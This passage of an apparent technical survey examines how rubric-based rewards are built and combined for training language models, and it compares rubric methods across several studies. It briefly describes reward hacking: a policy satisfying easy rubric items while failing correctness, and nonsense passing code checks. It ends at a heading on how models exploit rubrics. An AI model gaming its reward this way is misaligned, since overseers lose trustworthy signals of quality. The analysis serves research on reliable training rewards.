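Viswanathan and colleagues have a language model write the verifier programs. Their prompt tells it to write code only for syntax or format items that the code can check exactly. It should leave everything else to a "human expert", which the prompt suggests doing 95% of the time. The expert is fictional, and the judge grades those items. In the prompt's examples, the model writes a program to detect Arabic characters but defers on whether a course plan includes two mid-term exams and a final, since a plan could describe them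 in many ways. Even a simple check involves some interpretation, since the program for the banned word has to treat "scattered" as either a violation or a different word.

Viswanathan and colleagues score a program's verdict as 0 or 100 and average it with the judge's score for the same item. Suppose an 85-word response breaks the length requirement. If the program gives it 0 but the judge misses the violation and gives it 90, the item scores 45, so a plain violation gets nearly half credit. But averaging also limits the damage from a bad program. For example, a program passed the garbled Spanish translation described earlier, while the judge gave it 0.

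Testing the programs and the judge separately suggests that they work best together. On FollowBench, the share of responses that met every constraint was 73.6% after training with programs alone, 73.8% with the judge alone and 75.3% with both. But the model trained with the judge alone did better on format constraints than the one trained with programs alone (68.7% against 64.0%), even though the programs mainly check format. And when training started from a model without instruction tuning, adding the programs lowered the overall result from 55.3% to 51.7%.

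### The weighted sum

The most common way to combine the verdicts is the weighted sum introduced earlier, divided here by the total of the weights $w_k$. With $s_k$ equal to 1 if the response passes item $k$ and 0 if it fails, the reward is

$$r = \frac{\sum_k w_k s_k}{\sum_k w_k}.$$

The weights in the sky rubric add up to 13, so C, which loses only the 2 points for the banned word, gets 11/13.

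| Response | Correct cause (5) | Under 80 words (3) | Child's level (3) | No banned word (2) | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | yes | yes | 1.00 |
| B | yes | no | no | no | 0.38 |
| C | yes | yes | yes | no | 0.85 |
| D | no | yes | yes | yes | 0.62 |

The false answer D scores well above the correct answer B. D fails the most important item, correctness, which is worth 5 points, but the other three items are worth 8 together. B would overtake D only if correctness had a weight above 8. A policy can exploit a summed reward like this by satisfying easy items instead of a hard one.

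Gunjal and colleagues divide each reward by the rubric's total weight to make rewards comparable between prompts with different rubrics. This makes almost no difference with GRPO, because every reward in a group is divided by the same constant, which cancels out when the advantages are computed.

For the same reason, penalizing a behavior is often equivalent to rewarding its absence. Rao and Callison-Burch allow negative weights, divide the total by the sum of the positive weights, and clip the result to between 0 and 1. With this formula, the sky rubric could deduct 2 points for using "scattering" and award none for avoiding it. The rewards would become 1.00, 0.27, 0.82 and 0.55, which are the old ones shifted and stretched, so the GRPO advantages would stay the same. Only clipping can change the advantages. A response that failed every other item and also used "scattering" would score below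 zero, and clipping would raise its reward to 0, the same as for a response that failed those items but avoided the word.

### Do the weights matter?

Gunjal and colleagues calculate the reward using the labels in their rubrics, not the numerical weights. An Essential item counts 1.0, an Important one 0.7, an Optional one 0.3 and a Pitfall 0.9. In the bicarbonate rubric from the previous section, the most important items had a weight of 5 and the pitfall had −1, about 4% of the total in absolute terms. The label weights raise the pitfall's share to 17% (0.9/5.3). The researchers set these values by hand and describe fixed weights as potentially brittle.

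In their ablation, described in the previous section, importance labels did not appear to help. The HealthBench score rose from 37.2% to 38.8% without them, though a difference that small could be due to chance. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a study of aggregation in rubric-based training, also found that weights had little effect. A 4-billion-parameter model trained on its medical rubrics with a weighted sum scored 32.1 on HealthBench, and one trained with different weights scored 32.0.

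Many weightings may rank most of the responses in a group the same way. A beats every other sky response under any positive weights, because it passes everything they pass and at least one more item. Weights decide the order only when each response passes something the other fails, as with B and D. Weights can also create ties. A response that passed only the items on length and the banned word would earn 3 + 2 points, the same number B earns for a correct explanation.

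### One score for the whole rubric

Gunjal and colleagues also tried letting the judge decide how much each criterion counts. The judge reads the instruction, the response and the whole rubric with its labels, and gives a single mark from 1 to 10, which the researchers rescale to lie between 0 and 1. The judge doesn't have to add points for each criterion D meets, so one that took account of why the user wanted an explanation could give D a 2, on the grounds that a false explanation is worthless however well it suits a child.

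When the judge gives a single mark for all the items together, nobody can see how it arrived at that mark. It may also conflate items, which separate calls are meant to prevent. Because the marks are whole numbers from 1 to 10, a group of sixteen responses must contain ties. Even so, Gunjal and colleagues obtained their best overall results with this method. They note that the weighted sum offers more control and is easier to interpret, and they leave the choice to practitioners.

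*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* made the same comparison while keeping the wording of the criteria fixed. Over three training runs each, models trained with the single score averaged 34.9 on HealthBench, and models trained with the weighted sum averaged 32.1. This makes it less likely that Gunjal and colleagues' result was due only to their particular rubrics or weights, although both studies trained fairly small models and both comparisons include medicine.

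### Items that must hold together

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* proposes a stricter rule called ProRubric. A language model divides each rubric into two to five groups before training. In medical triage, for instance, the groups might cover ruling out dangerous conditions, working out the diagnosis and deciding where to send the patient. A group earns its weight only if the response satisfies every item in it:

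$$r = \frac{\sum_g W_g \prod_{k \in g} s_k}{\sum_g W_g}, \qquad W_g = \sum_{k \in g} w_k.$$

If any item in group $g$ fails, the product is zero and the group earns nothing. In practice, the language model rewrites each group as one description, and the judge gives one verdict on it without receiving the separate items. The description ends with a failure clause, which names something, such as delaying urgent care, that defeats the group's purpose whatever else the response contains.

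Grouping items changes which improvements raise the reward most. Take three items of weight $w$, and suppose the policy satisfies each with an independent probability $p$. Under a weighted sum, a small increase in the probability of satisfying one item raises the expected reward by $w$ per unit of probability. If the three form a group that gives $3w$ only when all of them hold, the same increase raises the expected reward by $3wp^2$ per unit. This is $0.75w$ at $p = 0.5$, less than under the sum, and $2.43w$ at $p = 0.9$. The policy therefore gains much more from completing a group it has nearly mastered than from an isolated success.

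The same rule can deprive a policy of feedback. If all four sky items formed one group, A would earn 1 and the rest 0, so a set of responses without an A would all earn 0. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* found this problem when it put every item in a single group. In about two thirds of the sets, all the responses received the same reward, which gives GRPO nothing to learn from. The HealthBench score was 33.5, compared with 35.0 for ProRubric.

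Grouping the criteria doesn't help B either. If correctness and the child's level form one group, worth 8 points, and length and the banned word form another, worth 5, B gets nothing because it fails an item in each. C gets 0.62. D still gets 0.38 for following the formal constraints, so points in one group can make up for failure in another.

A version of ProRubric with partial credit for each group scored 35.1, about the same as the strict version, and the single overall score nearly matched both, so strictness may not be why ProRubric works. Under all three rules, the judge considers related items together and no item earns its points alone. The weighted sum trailed the alternatives by much more on physician-written criteria withheld from training than on HealthBench's ordinary score.

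### Treating the rubric as a test

Yazdani and colleagues borrow a model from educational testing called item response theory. They treat rubric items like exam questions and use the pattern of passes and failures as evidence of one underlying quality, $z$. Each item has a difficulty $b_k$ and a discrimination $a_k$, and the probability that a response of quality $z$ passes it is

$$P(s_k = 1 \mid z) = \Phi\big(a_k(z - b_k)\big),$$

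where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. A response whose quality equals the item's difficulty has an even chance of passing. Discrimination sets how sharply the chance rises around that point. An item that good and bad responses pass almost equally often has a discrimination close to zero and reveals little.

The reward is the most probable quality given all the verdicts, assuming beforehand that quality follows a normal distribution with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$:

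$$\hat{z} = \arg\max_z \left[\sum_k \log P(s_k \mid z) - \frac{z^2}{2\sigma^2}\right].$$

A small neural network predicts each item's difficulty and discrimination from the text of the prompt and the item. Yazdani and colleagues update it during training, because items become easier as the policy improves. Its predictions are rough, with rank correlations of 0.38 to 0.48 between predicted and observed difficulty.

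Two responses with the same number of points can now receive different rewards, depending on which items they passed. But passing an extra item always raises the reward if the other verdicts stay the same, so A must still come first among the four sky responses. The order of B and D depends on the item parameters. Suppose that $\sigma = 1$, the four items have equal discrimination, and all except correctness have a difficulty of 0. Then B overtakes D only when the difficulty of correctness exceeds about 6, where an average response has less than one chance in a billion of passing that item. It is more realistic for B to overtake D through a difference in discrimination, which happens when all four items have a difficulty of 0 and correctness is more than three times as discriminating as each of the others.

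The points a rubric writer assigns to an item represent how much that requirement should count, while the item's discrimination measures how well a verdict on it indicates the quality that all the items share. A vital safety warning would therefore have little effect on $\hat{z}$ if it appeared about equally often in good and bad responses. The model also assumes that better responses are more likely to pass each item, which is false when requirements conflict, such as one for brevity and one for detail.

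Yazdani and colleagues compared the item response reward with the weighted sum on four datasets, using the share of available rubric points as the test score. Qwen3.5-4B averaged 73.8 after training on the weighted sum and 75.5 after training on the item response reward, even though the test measures the weighted sum itself. They also tested POW3R and DIVA, which keep a weighted sum but adjust the weights according to how much the current responses differ on each item. POW3R scored 74.7 and DIVA scored 73.1.

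The advantage didn't carry over to other models. The share of items passed was 0.2 points lower with the item response reward than with the weighted sum for a smaller Qwen model, and 0.1 points higher for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Each condition had only one training run, so the 1.7-point gain on Qwen3.5-4B may be partly due to chance.

### From reward to training update

The table shows the GRPO advantages for the sky responses, calculated from their weighted-sum rewards with the formula given earlier. For comparison, it also shows the advantages calculated from the helpfulness scores of an imaginary judge that scores mainly for accurate, informative explanations and gives little weight to the user's constraints.

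| Response | Rubric reward | Advantage | Helpfulness score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 1.24 | 8 | 0.33 |
| B | 0.38 | −1.40 | 9 | 1.00 |
| C | 0.85 | 0.58 | 8 | 0.33 |
| D | 0.62 | −0.41 | 5 | −1.67 |

B's advantage is positive under the helpfulness scores and negative under the rubric, so training encourages B most in the first case and discourages it most in the second. The scores are invented and show only that this can happen. A careful judge of helpfulness might well have noticed B's 200 words. Neither reward is fully satisfactory. Rewarding helpfulness teaches the policy to ignore three of the user's four requests, while the rubric discourages a correct explanation more strongly than a false one.

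C has a positive advantage under both rewards, so training makes the whole response more likely, including the banned word. With the rubric reward, the policy still learns to avoid the word to some extent, because A has a higher advantage than C. With the helpfulness reward, A and C have the same advantage, so the policy doesn't learn to avoid the word.

Dividing by the standard deviation can also magnify trivial differences. If three responses earned 0.90 and a fourth earned 0.92, the fourth would have an advantage of 1.73, more than A has for beating three flawed responses. A gap of 0.02 could easily be noise from the judge. Gunjal and colleagues use groups of sixteen responses, which makes the mean steadier but doesn't remove this effect.

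Many criteria in a rubric don't help distinguish between responses. Yazdani and colleagues found that between 52.3% and 80.5% of criteria, depending on the dataset and policy, received the same verdict for every response in a group. In a weighted sum, these criteria add the same amount to every response's score, so often fewer than half of the written criteria affect the comparison.

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* uses DPO with only two responses per prompt. Before training, Viswanathan and colleagues keep the 40% of pairs with the largest difference on any single checklist item, because pairs that are too similar would teach the policy little. Training then uses the order of the two weighted scores but not the size of the gap between them.

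This makes the order of B and D more important than it is in GRPO, where both have negative advantages in the group of four. If they were the only two responses, D would be the chosen response and B the rejected one, so DPO would train the policy to prefer D's false explanation to B's true one. The filter would probably keep the pair, because the two responses differ as much as possible on every item.

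The choice of filter seems to matter little. Viswanathan and colleagues also tried ranking pairs by the difference between the two overall scores, which performed almost the same as their own method when they discarded 20% or 40% of the pairs. Discarding 90% hurt performance badly with either filter, so training apparently requires some of the closer comparisons too.

### The cost of judging

Scoring each checklist item separately takes a lot of compute. Viswanathan and colleagues needed about four days on eight H100 GPUs to grade two responses to each of 130,000 instructions. With five items per checklist and 25 sampled scores per item, that would be 32.5 million scores. Training the model on the resulting pairs took about three hours on the same amount of hardware.

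Taking fewer samples per item shortens the grading considerably.

| Samples per item | Grading time |
|---|---|
| 25 | 92 hours |
| 10 | 72 hours |
| 5 | 40 hours |
| 3 | 32 hours |

With five samples the job takes 57% less time. Results on IFEval and InFoBench stayed about the same with any of these numbers of samples, but results on FollowBench became less consistent below 25 samples, with clear losses on content and situation constraints. Viswanathan and colleagues infer that a noisy score is enough for most purposes and that averaging helps with difficult, ambiguous constraints.

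With DPO, developers can finish grading before training and reuse the pairs. GRPO needs new verdicts at every step, and the policy cannot update until they arrive. Gunjal and colleagues' rubrics have 7.5 items on average, so judging each item separately for sixteen responses would take about 120 judge calls per prompt, compared with sixteen if each response received a single overall score. ProRubric needs at most five verdicts per response. Developers can also use a cheaper judge. In Rao and Callison-Burch's test on research reports, Gemini 3 Flash cost a fifth to a sixth as much as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and ranked the three systems in the same order, although the two judges disagreed on about a fifth of the individual verdicts.

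Yazdani and colleagues reduce the number of verdicts by choosing which items to judge, as an adaptive exam chooses its next question. Their model estimates how informative each remaining item would be about the current responses. Among equally discriminating items, the most informative is one that a response has an even chance of passing. An item with a 99% chance of being passed is about a ninth as informative. After each item is judged, the method updates its estimates of response quality and chooses the next one.

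Judging half the items in this way cut judging time by about 49% and the time per training step by 24 to 29%. The average share of rubric points was 73.9, about the same as the 73.8 for a weighted sum with every item judged. Choosing half the items at random for the weighted sum lowered its score to 71.4. However, judging only half the items lost nearly all the benefit of the item response reward, which scored 75.2 with every item judged and the network's predictions held fixed. Judging 80% of the items kept most of that benefit, with a score of 74.9.

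## Do tailored rubrics train better models than fixed criteria?

The cleanest test would train two copies of a model on the same instructions with the same judge, scoring one copy with a rubric written for each instruction and the other with a fixed rubric. Only a few researchers have done something close to this. Most compare complete training methods, which also differ in the judge, the information it receives and how it combines verdicts. These comparisons help a developer choose a method, but they can't show that tailored criteria caused the better results.

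### Checklists against reward models and plain judges

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* contains the broadest comparison of complete methods. Viswanathan and colleagues trained five copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which already follows instructions fairly well, on WildChat conversations, changing only how they decided which of two responses was better. For one copy, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model graded responses against checklists. The same model rated the four UltraFeedback attributes for a second copy and gave one overall score for a third. The other two copies learned from the reward models Skywork (27 billion parameters) and ArmoRM (8 billion).

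The IFEval, InFoBench and FollowBench benchmarks test whether a model follows constraints. Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval use ordinary user requests and report how often a judge prefers the model's answer to one from a version of GPT-4. The table gives the mean of IFEval's four scores and, for FollowBench, the percentage of responses that met every constraint.

| Source of the reward | IFEval | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
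|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 77.3 | 78.1 | 71.4 | 51.3 | 33.5 |
| Checklists | 78.6 | 84.1 | 75.3 | 54.6 | 36.2 |
| Skywork reward model | 76.4 | 82.0 | 69.5 | 55.1 | 44.8 |
| ArmoRM reward model | 76.0 | 83.5 | 70.4 | 50.8 | 37.6 |
| UltraFeedback attributes | 74.6 | 80.0 | 72.6 | 52.8 | 33.7 |
| Plain judge | 75.2 | 76.1 | 70.3 | 51.0 | 28.8 |

Only checklist training improved the model on all five benchmarks. Training with Skywork did much better than checklist training on AlpacaEval and slightly better on Arena-Hard, but it made the model worse at IFEval and FollowBench. Skywork's lead on AlpacaEval falls from 8.6 points to 4.4 when the scores are corrected for answer length, so length explains some of the lead. A developer who cares mostly about general conversation would still have a reason to choose Skywork.

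The UltraFeedback score of 72.6 on FollowBench is doubtful, because the published scores for the benchmark's five difficulty levels average 70.1. The scores for the last three levels are identical to the plain judge's, so the mistake may be in the level scores rather than the average. The fixed attributes improved the model if 72.6 is correct, but made it worse if 70.1 is.

These methods differ in more than specificity. The reward models had their own training data and were smaller than the checklist judge. The checklist method also used verifier programs and weaker models' attempts at each instruction. Its checklists weren't fully tailored, since each included the same requirement with the maximum weight of 100.

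The plain judge is the closest control. Training on its overall scores lowered results on all five benchmarks, though only by 0.3 points on Arena-Hard. Training with checklists raised all five, and the lead over the plain judge ranges from 3.4 points on IFEval to 8.0 on InFoBench. Verifier programs account for only part of the lead on FollowBench, as the earlier test without them shows. However, the checklist items were both explicit and tailored to the instruction, so this comparison cannot separate the effect of tailoring from the effect of having explicit items.

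Much of the FollowBench gain also depended on showing the checklists' author some failed attempts, which goes beyond tailoring.

Viswanathan and colleagues also checked whether the policy benefited only from a larger model's knowledge. They trained a copy to imitate answers by the 72-billion-parameter model, and it got worse on most benchmarks, falling to 32.6 on Arena-Hard. But when they started from the pretrained Qwen2.5-7B, imitating WildChat responses beat checklists on FollowBench, 55.8 to 51.7. Checklists seem to work better for refining a model that can already follow instructions than for teaching a model to follow them.

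### A generic rubric against a specific one

Gunjal and colleagues trained the pretrained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO and compared several rewards, all from the same judge, GPT-4o-mini. Their generic rubric gives equal weight to whether a response is factually correct, answers every essential part of the question, is concise, and meets the user's practical needs. They used HealthBench to test the models trained on medical questions, and GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, to test those trained on science questions.

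Gunjal and colleagues released one version of their results in July 2025 and presented another at the ICLR conference in 2026. The 2026 scores below come from a third-party summary of the conference version. Where a cell has two numbers, the first score is for rubrics by o3-mini and the second is for rubrics by GPT-4o.

| Reward | HealthBench, 2025 | HealthBench, 2026 | GPQA, 2025 | GPQA, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
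| Plain judge | 24.9 | 25.5 | 34.1 | 34.8 |
| Judge with a reference answer | 31.6 | 28.9 | 37.8 | 36.5 |
| Generic rubric, weighted sum | 24.7 | 12.5 | 34.9 | 31.7 |
| Specific rubric, weighted sum | 25.6 / 29.8 | 29.7 | 33.3 / 30.3 | 36.9 |
| Specific rubric, single mark | 31.1 / 31.9 | 31.2 | 38.6 / 36.6 | 37.6 |

In the 2025 version, switching from generic to specific criteria raised the HealthBench score less than changing the model that wrote the rubrics or the way the judge's verdicts were combined. The generic rubric did about as well as no rubric, and specific rubrics written by o3-mini beat it by only 0.9 points when the verdicts were added up in the same way. Using GPT-4o to write the specific rubrics added another 4.2 points. With o3-mini's rubrics, replacing the weighted sum with a single overall score added 5.5 points.

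On GPQA, the model trained with the generic rubric scored higher than the models trained with either set of specific rubrics under a weighted sum. The standard deviations over four repetitions of the test range from 2 to 5 points for these three models, so their ranking is weak evidence of which reward is better.

Specific rubrics have a much larger advantage in the 2026 scores. The generic rubric's HealthBench score is half what it was in 2025 and only 4.8 points above the untrained base model's, while scores for the other rewards changed far less. The summary also doesn't quite match the official abstract. Gunjal and colleagues claim there a relative gain over the plain judge of up to 31% on HealthBench, but the summary's rise from 25.5 to 31.2 is a gain of 22%. Specific rubrics beat the generic one on HealthBench in both versions, but the difference could be anywhere from 1 to 17 points.

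The generic rubric may also have failed for reasons other than being generic. Its four equally weighted yes/no items allow only five different rewards, so a group of sixteen responses must contain many ties. A quarter of the reward was for concision, which could discourage the detail that physicians' criteria often require. A longer fixed rubric without the concision item might have done better.

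An ablation in the 2025 version avoids the problem of coarse sums because the judge read the whole rubric and gave a single mark. Training on HealthBench prompts led to a score of 29.0 with the generic rubric and 37.2 with tailored rubrics. However, the model that wrote the tailored rubrics had seen reference answers. In the comparison of rubric sources described earlier, training with tailored rubrics written without reference answers led to a score of 32.0, which reduces the advantage over the generic rubric from about 8 points to 3.

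### Four rewards on the same questions

Li and colleagues came closest to a controlled test, training Qwen3-4B-Base four times on the same questions with the same GRPO setup and changing only the reward. The first reward was a judge's overall score, given without a rubric. The second was based on a general rubric, which applied criteria such as accuracy, completeness and clarity to every question. The third measured how similar the response was to a reference answer. The fourth was based on rubrics specific to each question, written along with the questions from web documents.

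| Benchmark | No rubric | General rubric | Reference answer | Specific rubrics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 47.56 | 49.00 | 49.01 | 49.36 |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 85.97 | 86.05 | 85.67 | 86.96 |
| HumanEval+ (programming) | 33.54 | 34.76 | 29.88 | 34.76 |
| MBPP+ (programming) | 62.16 | 61.90 | 61.40 | 63.16 |
| HealthBench | 44.43 | 45.97 | 50.13 | 41.45 |
| WritingBench | 38.84 | 39.19 | 37.12 | 38.24 |
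| IFEval | 34.20 | 45.66 | 10.54 | 54.88 |
| Average | 49.53 | 51.79 | 46.25 | 52.69 |

Specific rubrics have the highest average and come first or tie for first on five of the seven benchmarks. Li and colleagues conclude that these rubrics are the most robust choice across tasks, though they acknowledge that no reward was best on every benchmark. But nearly all of the variation in the averages comes from IFEval. Without it, the general rubric has the highest average at 52.81, followed by specific rubrics at 52.32, the reference answer at 52.20 and no rubric at 52.08.

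The IFEval result is the strongest direct evidence for tailoring in either experiment. IFEval's instructions set constraints on features such as length, format and keywords. These constraints vary between requests, and a rubric item such as "clarity" can't express them. The specific rubrics could include them, and they beat the general rubric by 9.22 points. The starting model had no instruction tuning, which might have produced some of the same gain. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which was already instruction-tuned, gained only 1.3 points on IFEval from checklist training.

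On HealthBench, specific rubrics scored lowest of the four, 4.52 points below the general rubric and about 3 below the judge with no rubric. This makes the headline gains look less impressive. Li and colleagues report that their method beats continued pretraining on the same documents by 6.4 points on HealthBench and a right-or-wrong reward by 5.4, but a judge with no rubric would have beaten continued pretraining by 9.4.

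It isn't clear why specific rubrics improved HealthBench scores for Gunjal and colleagues but lowered them for Li and colleagues. The policy in Gunjal and colleagues' ablation trained on other HealthBench conversations, while only about 14% of Li and colleagues' questions from web documents concerned medicine. A policy trained with a rubric specific to one document may learn to cover the points in that document but learn little about what a worried patient needs to know, whereas a criterion such as completeness applies to both kinds of question. Li and colleagues suggest only that broad dimensions of quality can be enough for some benchmarks. The reference answer produced the highest HealthBench score in their experiment, so the problem can't simply be that the documents lacked useful medical content.

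### How much comes from having a list at all?

Both experiments include a plain judge, a generic rubric and specific rubrics, so we can roughly separate the effect of stating the criteria (plain judge to generic rubric) from the effect of tailoring them (generic to specific rubrics). For Gunjal and colleagues, the table shows results for models trained on HealthBench prompts with a single mark as the reward. The specific rubrics in this comparison were written without reference answers.

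| | Gunjal and colleagues, HealthBench | Li and colleagues, HealthBench | Li and colleagues, IFEval | Li and colleagues, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score with a plain judge | 23.9 | 44.4 | 34.2 | 49.5 |
| Change with a generic rubric | +5.1 | +1.5 | +11.5 | +2.3 |
| Further change with specific rubrics | +3.0 | −4.5 | +9.2 | +0.9 |

In every column, stating the criteria added more than tailoring them did, but this split is approximate. The scores in the first column come from separate experiments, so small differences may be noise. The specific rubrics in the other columns drew on a source document and a reference answer, so the last row includes the value of that extra information. The 2026 HealthBench results would reverse the order, because the generic rubric there did far worse than the plain judge.

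Evidence from judging supports the claim that a fixed list can help by itself. *Auto-Rubric* (2025) derives explicit criteria from HelpSteer3, a collection of human preferences. These criteria raised a Qwen3-32B judge's score on RewardBench2, a newer benchmark of known preferences, from 75.55% to 82.27%. The largest gain, from 56.86% to 82.35%, was on a subset called Ties, where the judge had struggled to reach a clear decision. Precise instruction following improved less, from 46.88% to 52.50%. Specific rubrics reduced this same weakness on IFEval, but general criteria seem to leave much of it in place.

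The fixed rubrics in the training experiments were also weak baselines. Four broad items, or a list such as accuracy, completeness and clarity, are about the least a developer would write. *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer* (2026) describes a project that grouped HealthBench's thousands of criteria into 29 shared ones and used those as a reward. *ActReview* (2026), which trains models to write peer reviews, includes a baseline rubric shared by all instances of a task. A rubric for a domain or task can contain much of what its instructions have in common, so tailoring probably has a smaller advantage over a good fixed rubric than over a list of four items.

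### What checklists do for a judge

Training is expensive, so many researchers instead test whether a rubric makes a judge model's evaluations agree more closely with people's. *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?* (Furuhashi, Nakayama et al., 2025) tested eight judges this way, from 7-billion-parameter models to GPT-4o. GPT-4o wrote the checklists using six methods. Each judge first evaluated every case ten times without a checklist. The paper then compared using no checklist, using one for every case, and using one only where the ten evaluations disagreed by more than a threshold.

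The results depended on the task. One test had 885 pairs of responses, most with a clear winner, and human annotators agreed on them more than 90% of the time. Six of the eight judges did worst on this test without a checklist. Using checklists only for uncertain cases often worked better than using them for all cases, and the effect of selective use was statistically significant in 20 of the 48 combinations of judge and checklist method.

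The other test had 250 responses with human scores from 1 to 5. Selective use made no significant difference in any combination, and for half of the judges the simplest kind of checklist led to the lowest agreement with people. The human raters didn't agree closely with one another (correlations were 0.35 on easy instructions and 0.52 on hard ones), so their scores were difficult for any judge to match. Furuhashi and colleagues also found that many checklist items that didn't bring a judge closer to the human scores overlapped with criteria people had written, so some of those items may be sound and the scores inconsistent.

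Using checklists selectively would save a good deal of computation, but disagreement between evaluations is an imperfect sign that a judge needs one. In the earlier translation example, the judge without a checklist gave the garbled text full marks almost every time. A rule that applied the checklist only when evaluations disagreed would have kept that score and missed the failure.

A reward that agrees better with known preferences also doesn't necessarily train a better model. Viswanathan and colleagues tested their checklist reward on RewardBench, with checklists written from the instruction alone. It chose the right response in 90.0% of ordinary chat pairs and 88.5% of reasoning pairs, compared with 96.9% and 97.3% for ArmoRM. It beat ArmoRM only on the harder chat pairs, 80.7% to 76.8%. Yet training with checklists produced the better policy on every benchmark except AlpacaEval. This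 may be because training depends on ranking two responses from the same policy, which are often more alike than the pairs in a benchmark.

### Large gains without a fixed-criteria baseline

Some of the largest reported improvements come from studies that compare a model only with itself before training, or with models trained in quite different ways. In *ComplexConstraints and Beyond*, Mehta, Panavas and colleagues (2026) had experts write 1,000 training instructions, each with 10 to 40 criteria. A typical task might be to draw up a schedule under many interacting conditions. They trained Qwen3-4B on about 900 of these instructions and rewarded each response according to the share of criteria it satisfied.

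| Model and test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, held-out instructions | 57.9% | 73.4% |
| Qwen3-4B, AdvancedIF | 28.2% | 36.6% |
| Qwen3-4B, MultiChallenge | 41.1% | 51.2% |
| GLM 4.6, CoreCraft | 25.4% | 36.8% |
| GLM 4.6, BFCL Parallel | 91.0% | 95.5% |
| GLM 4.6, τ²-Bench Retail | 68.7% | 76.1% |
| GLM 4.6, Toolathlon | 18.8% | 25.6% |

On the held-out instructions, the small model nearly matched an untrained Qwen3 model about sixty times its size, which scored 73.9%. AdvancedIF and MultiChallenge are instruction-following benchmarks built by other teams. All the training instructions were single requests, but the model improved most at remembering instructions over a conversation, where its MultiChallenge score rose from 23.6% to 45.7%. Mehta and colleagues suggest that keeping track of twenty requirements is the same skill whether they arrive together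 or one by one, but they haven't yet tested this in a controlled experiment.

The last four rows concern GLM 4.6, a much larger model with 355 billion parameters. After one training pass through CoreCraft, a simulated company in which the model uses software tools to complete tasks, it improved on three other tests of tool use. This is evidence that training on expert rubrics can help a large model with tasks unlike those it practised on.

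These results don't show that tailored criteria caused the gains, because no copy of either model was trained with a fixed rubric or a plain judge for comparison. Mehta and colleagues attribute the gains partly to the number of criteria, since a response that satisfies 28 of 30 items gets a noticeably higher reward than one that satisfies 15. A fixed list of 30 items could also give many different rewards, but for a particular instruction, many items wouldn't apply or every response would satisfy them.

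Mei and colleagues report a similar advantage for rubrics based on research. With GPT-5's rubrics and 1,000 training examples, their 8-billion-parameter model beat the best of several similar-sized models by 3.8 points on ResearchQA and 3.2 on DeepResearchBench. Those models had trained on as many as 90,000 examples. Mei and colleagues credit the quality of the reward, but the models also had different starting points, and theirs had first learned from 1,000 examples of a larger model using search tools. The comparison therefore shows that the whole recipe works with little data, but not how much the rubrics contributed.

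### When the test resembles the reward

Many of these benchmarks use rubrics themselves. HealthBench scores each response against criteria physicians wrote for that conversation. InFoBench divides each instruction into yes/no questions, as a checklist does. MultiChallenge and AdvancedIF also use rubrics written for each case. *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer* notes that researchers who train on generated rubrics usually report gains on either expert rubrics or standard benchmarks.

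Testing on expert rubrics is partly circular when the policy was also trained on rubrics. A policy that has learned to satisfy lists of separate items has practised the test's format as well as the underlying task, and the test can't detect faults that both sets of criteria leave out. For example, if the training rubrics and the physicians' criteria both mostly reward mentioning relevant facts, a policy could raise its score by mentioning more of them, even if patients found the longer answers harder to use.

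Circularity doesn't explain all the gains. Li and colleagues found the largest advantage for specific rubrics on IFEval, where programs check the constraints. Those rubrics did worst on HealthBench, even though the test's format should have favoured them. Checklists also beat the plain judge on Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval, which measure overall preference without a checklist.

The same objection applies to fixed rewards. Skywork learned from general preferences, which AlpacaEval also measures, so its large lead there is as circular as a rubric-trained model's lead on InFoBench. The checklist paper's results therefore leave open which benchmark better represents users. Someone who asks for a four-line message and gets five lines may care more about the constraint, while someone who asks an open question probably cares more about the answer as a whole.

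Checking responses with code avoids the bias of a judge but covers only part of what a user wants. Mehta and colleagues point out that nonsense can pass an IFEval test as long as it avoids commas and the letter "c". A gain on IFEval is therefore more convincing if general quality doesn't fall on other tests. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, health and writing scores fell slightly or substantially as IFEval scores rose.

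Another check is to judge the trained model's responses without the rubric. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used three language models to rate HealthBench responses from 1 to 7 on several dimensions without seeing the criteria. These models may still favor the same kinds of responses as the training judge. It would be more direct to have the people who wrote the instructions compare responses from two policies without knowing which reward trained each one.

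### Small models, noisy scores and interested authors

The models trained in the controlled comparisons all had 4 to 7 billion parameters. Li and colleagues tested only Qwen3-4B-Base. They expect their main findings to hold for larger models but lacked the computing resources to check. Tailored rubrics may help less with stronger models, because a stronger judge may infer what an instruction requires without a written rubric. They may also help more, because a stronger policy may satisfy every generic item on nearly every attempt, leaving only specific items to distinguish its responses.

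Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical questions using four different judges, each with and without specific rubrics. Rubrics added 4.7 points with a 7B judge, 0.1 with a 14B judge, 0.8 with a 32B judge and 2.6 with GPT-4o-mini. Rubrics helped most with the weakest judge, as one would expect, but the gain did not shrink steadily as the other judges got stronger. All four judges are far weaker than the best models of 2026, so the experiment is weak evidence of how much rubrics would help with a current frontier model as the judge.

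Noise is a serious problem for the smaller differences. Mehta and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with a single random seed and warn that the exact size of each gain is uncertain. Li and colleagues report one score per benchmark for each reward, with no error bars, so the 0.90-point average advantage they found for specific rubrics over a general one could disappear in another run. A gap of 9 points on IFEval is much less likely to be due to chance.

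Commercial interests also deserve some weight. Mehta and colleagues all work at Surge AI, and Gunjal and colleagues did their research at Scale AI. Both companies sell training data, including work by human experts, and would benefit if developers came to see rubrics as essential. Scale AI's website presents the 2025 results of Gunjal and colleagues as a relative gain of up to 28% on HealthBench. That figure compares the best specific rubrics with the plain judge. Training with a judge that had a reference answer gave a score of 31.6, compared with 31.9 for the rubrics, which the company describes as matching or surpassing the stronger baseline.

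## How do models exploit a rubric?

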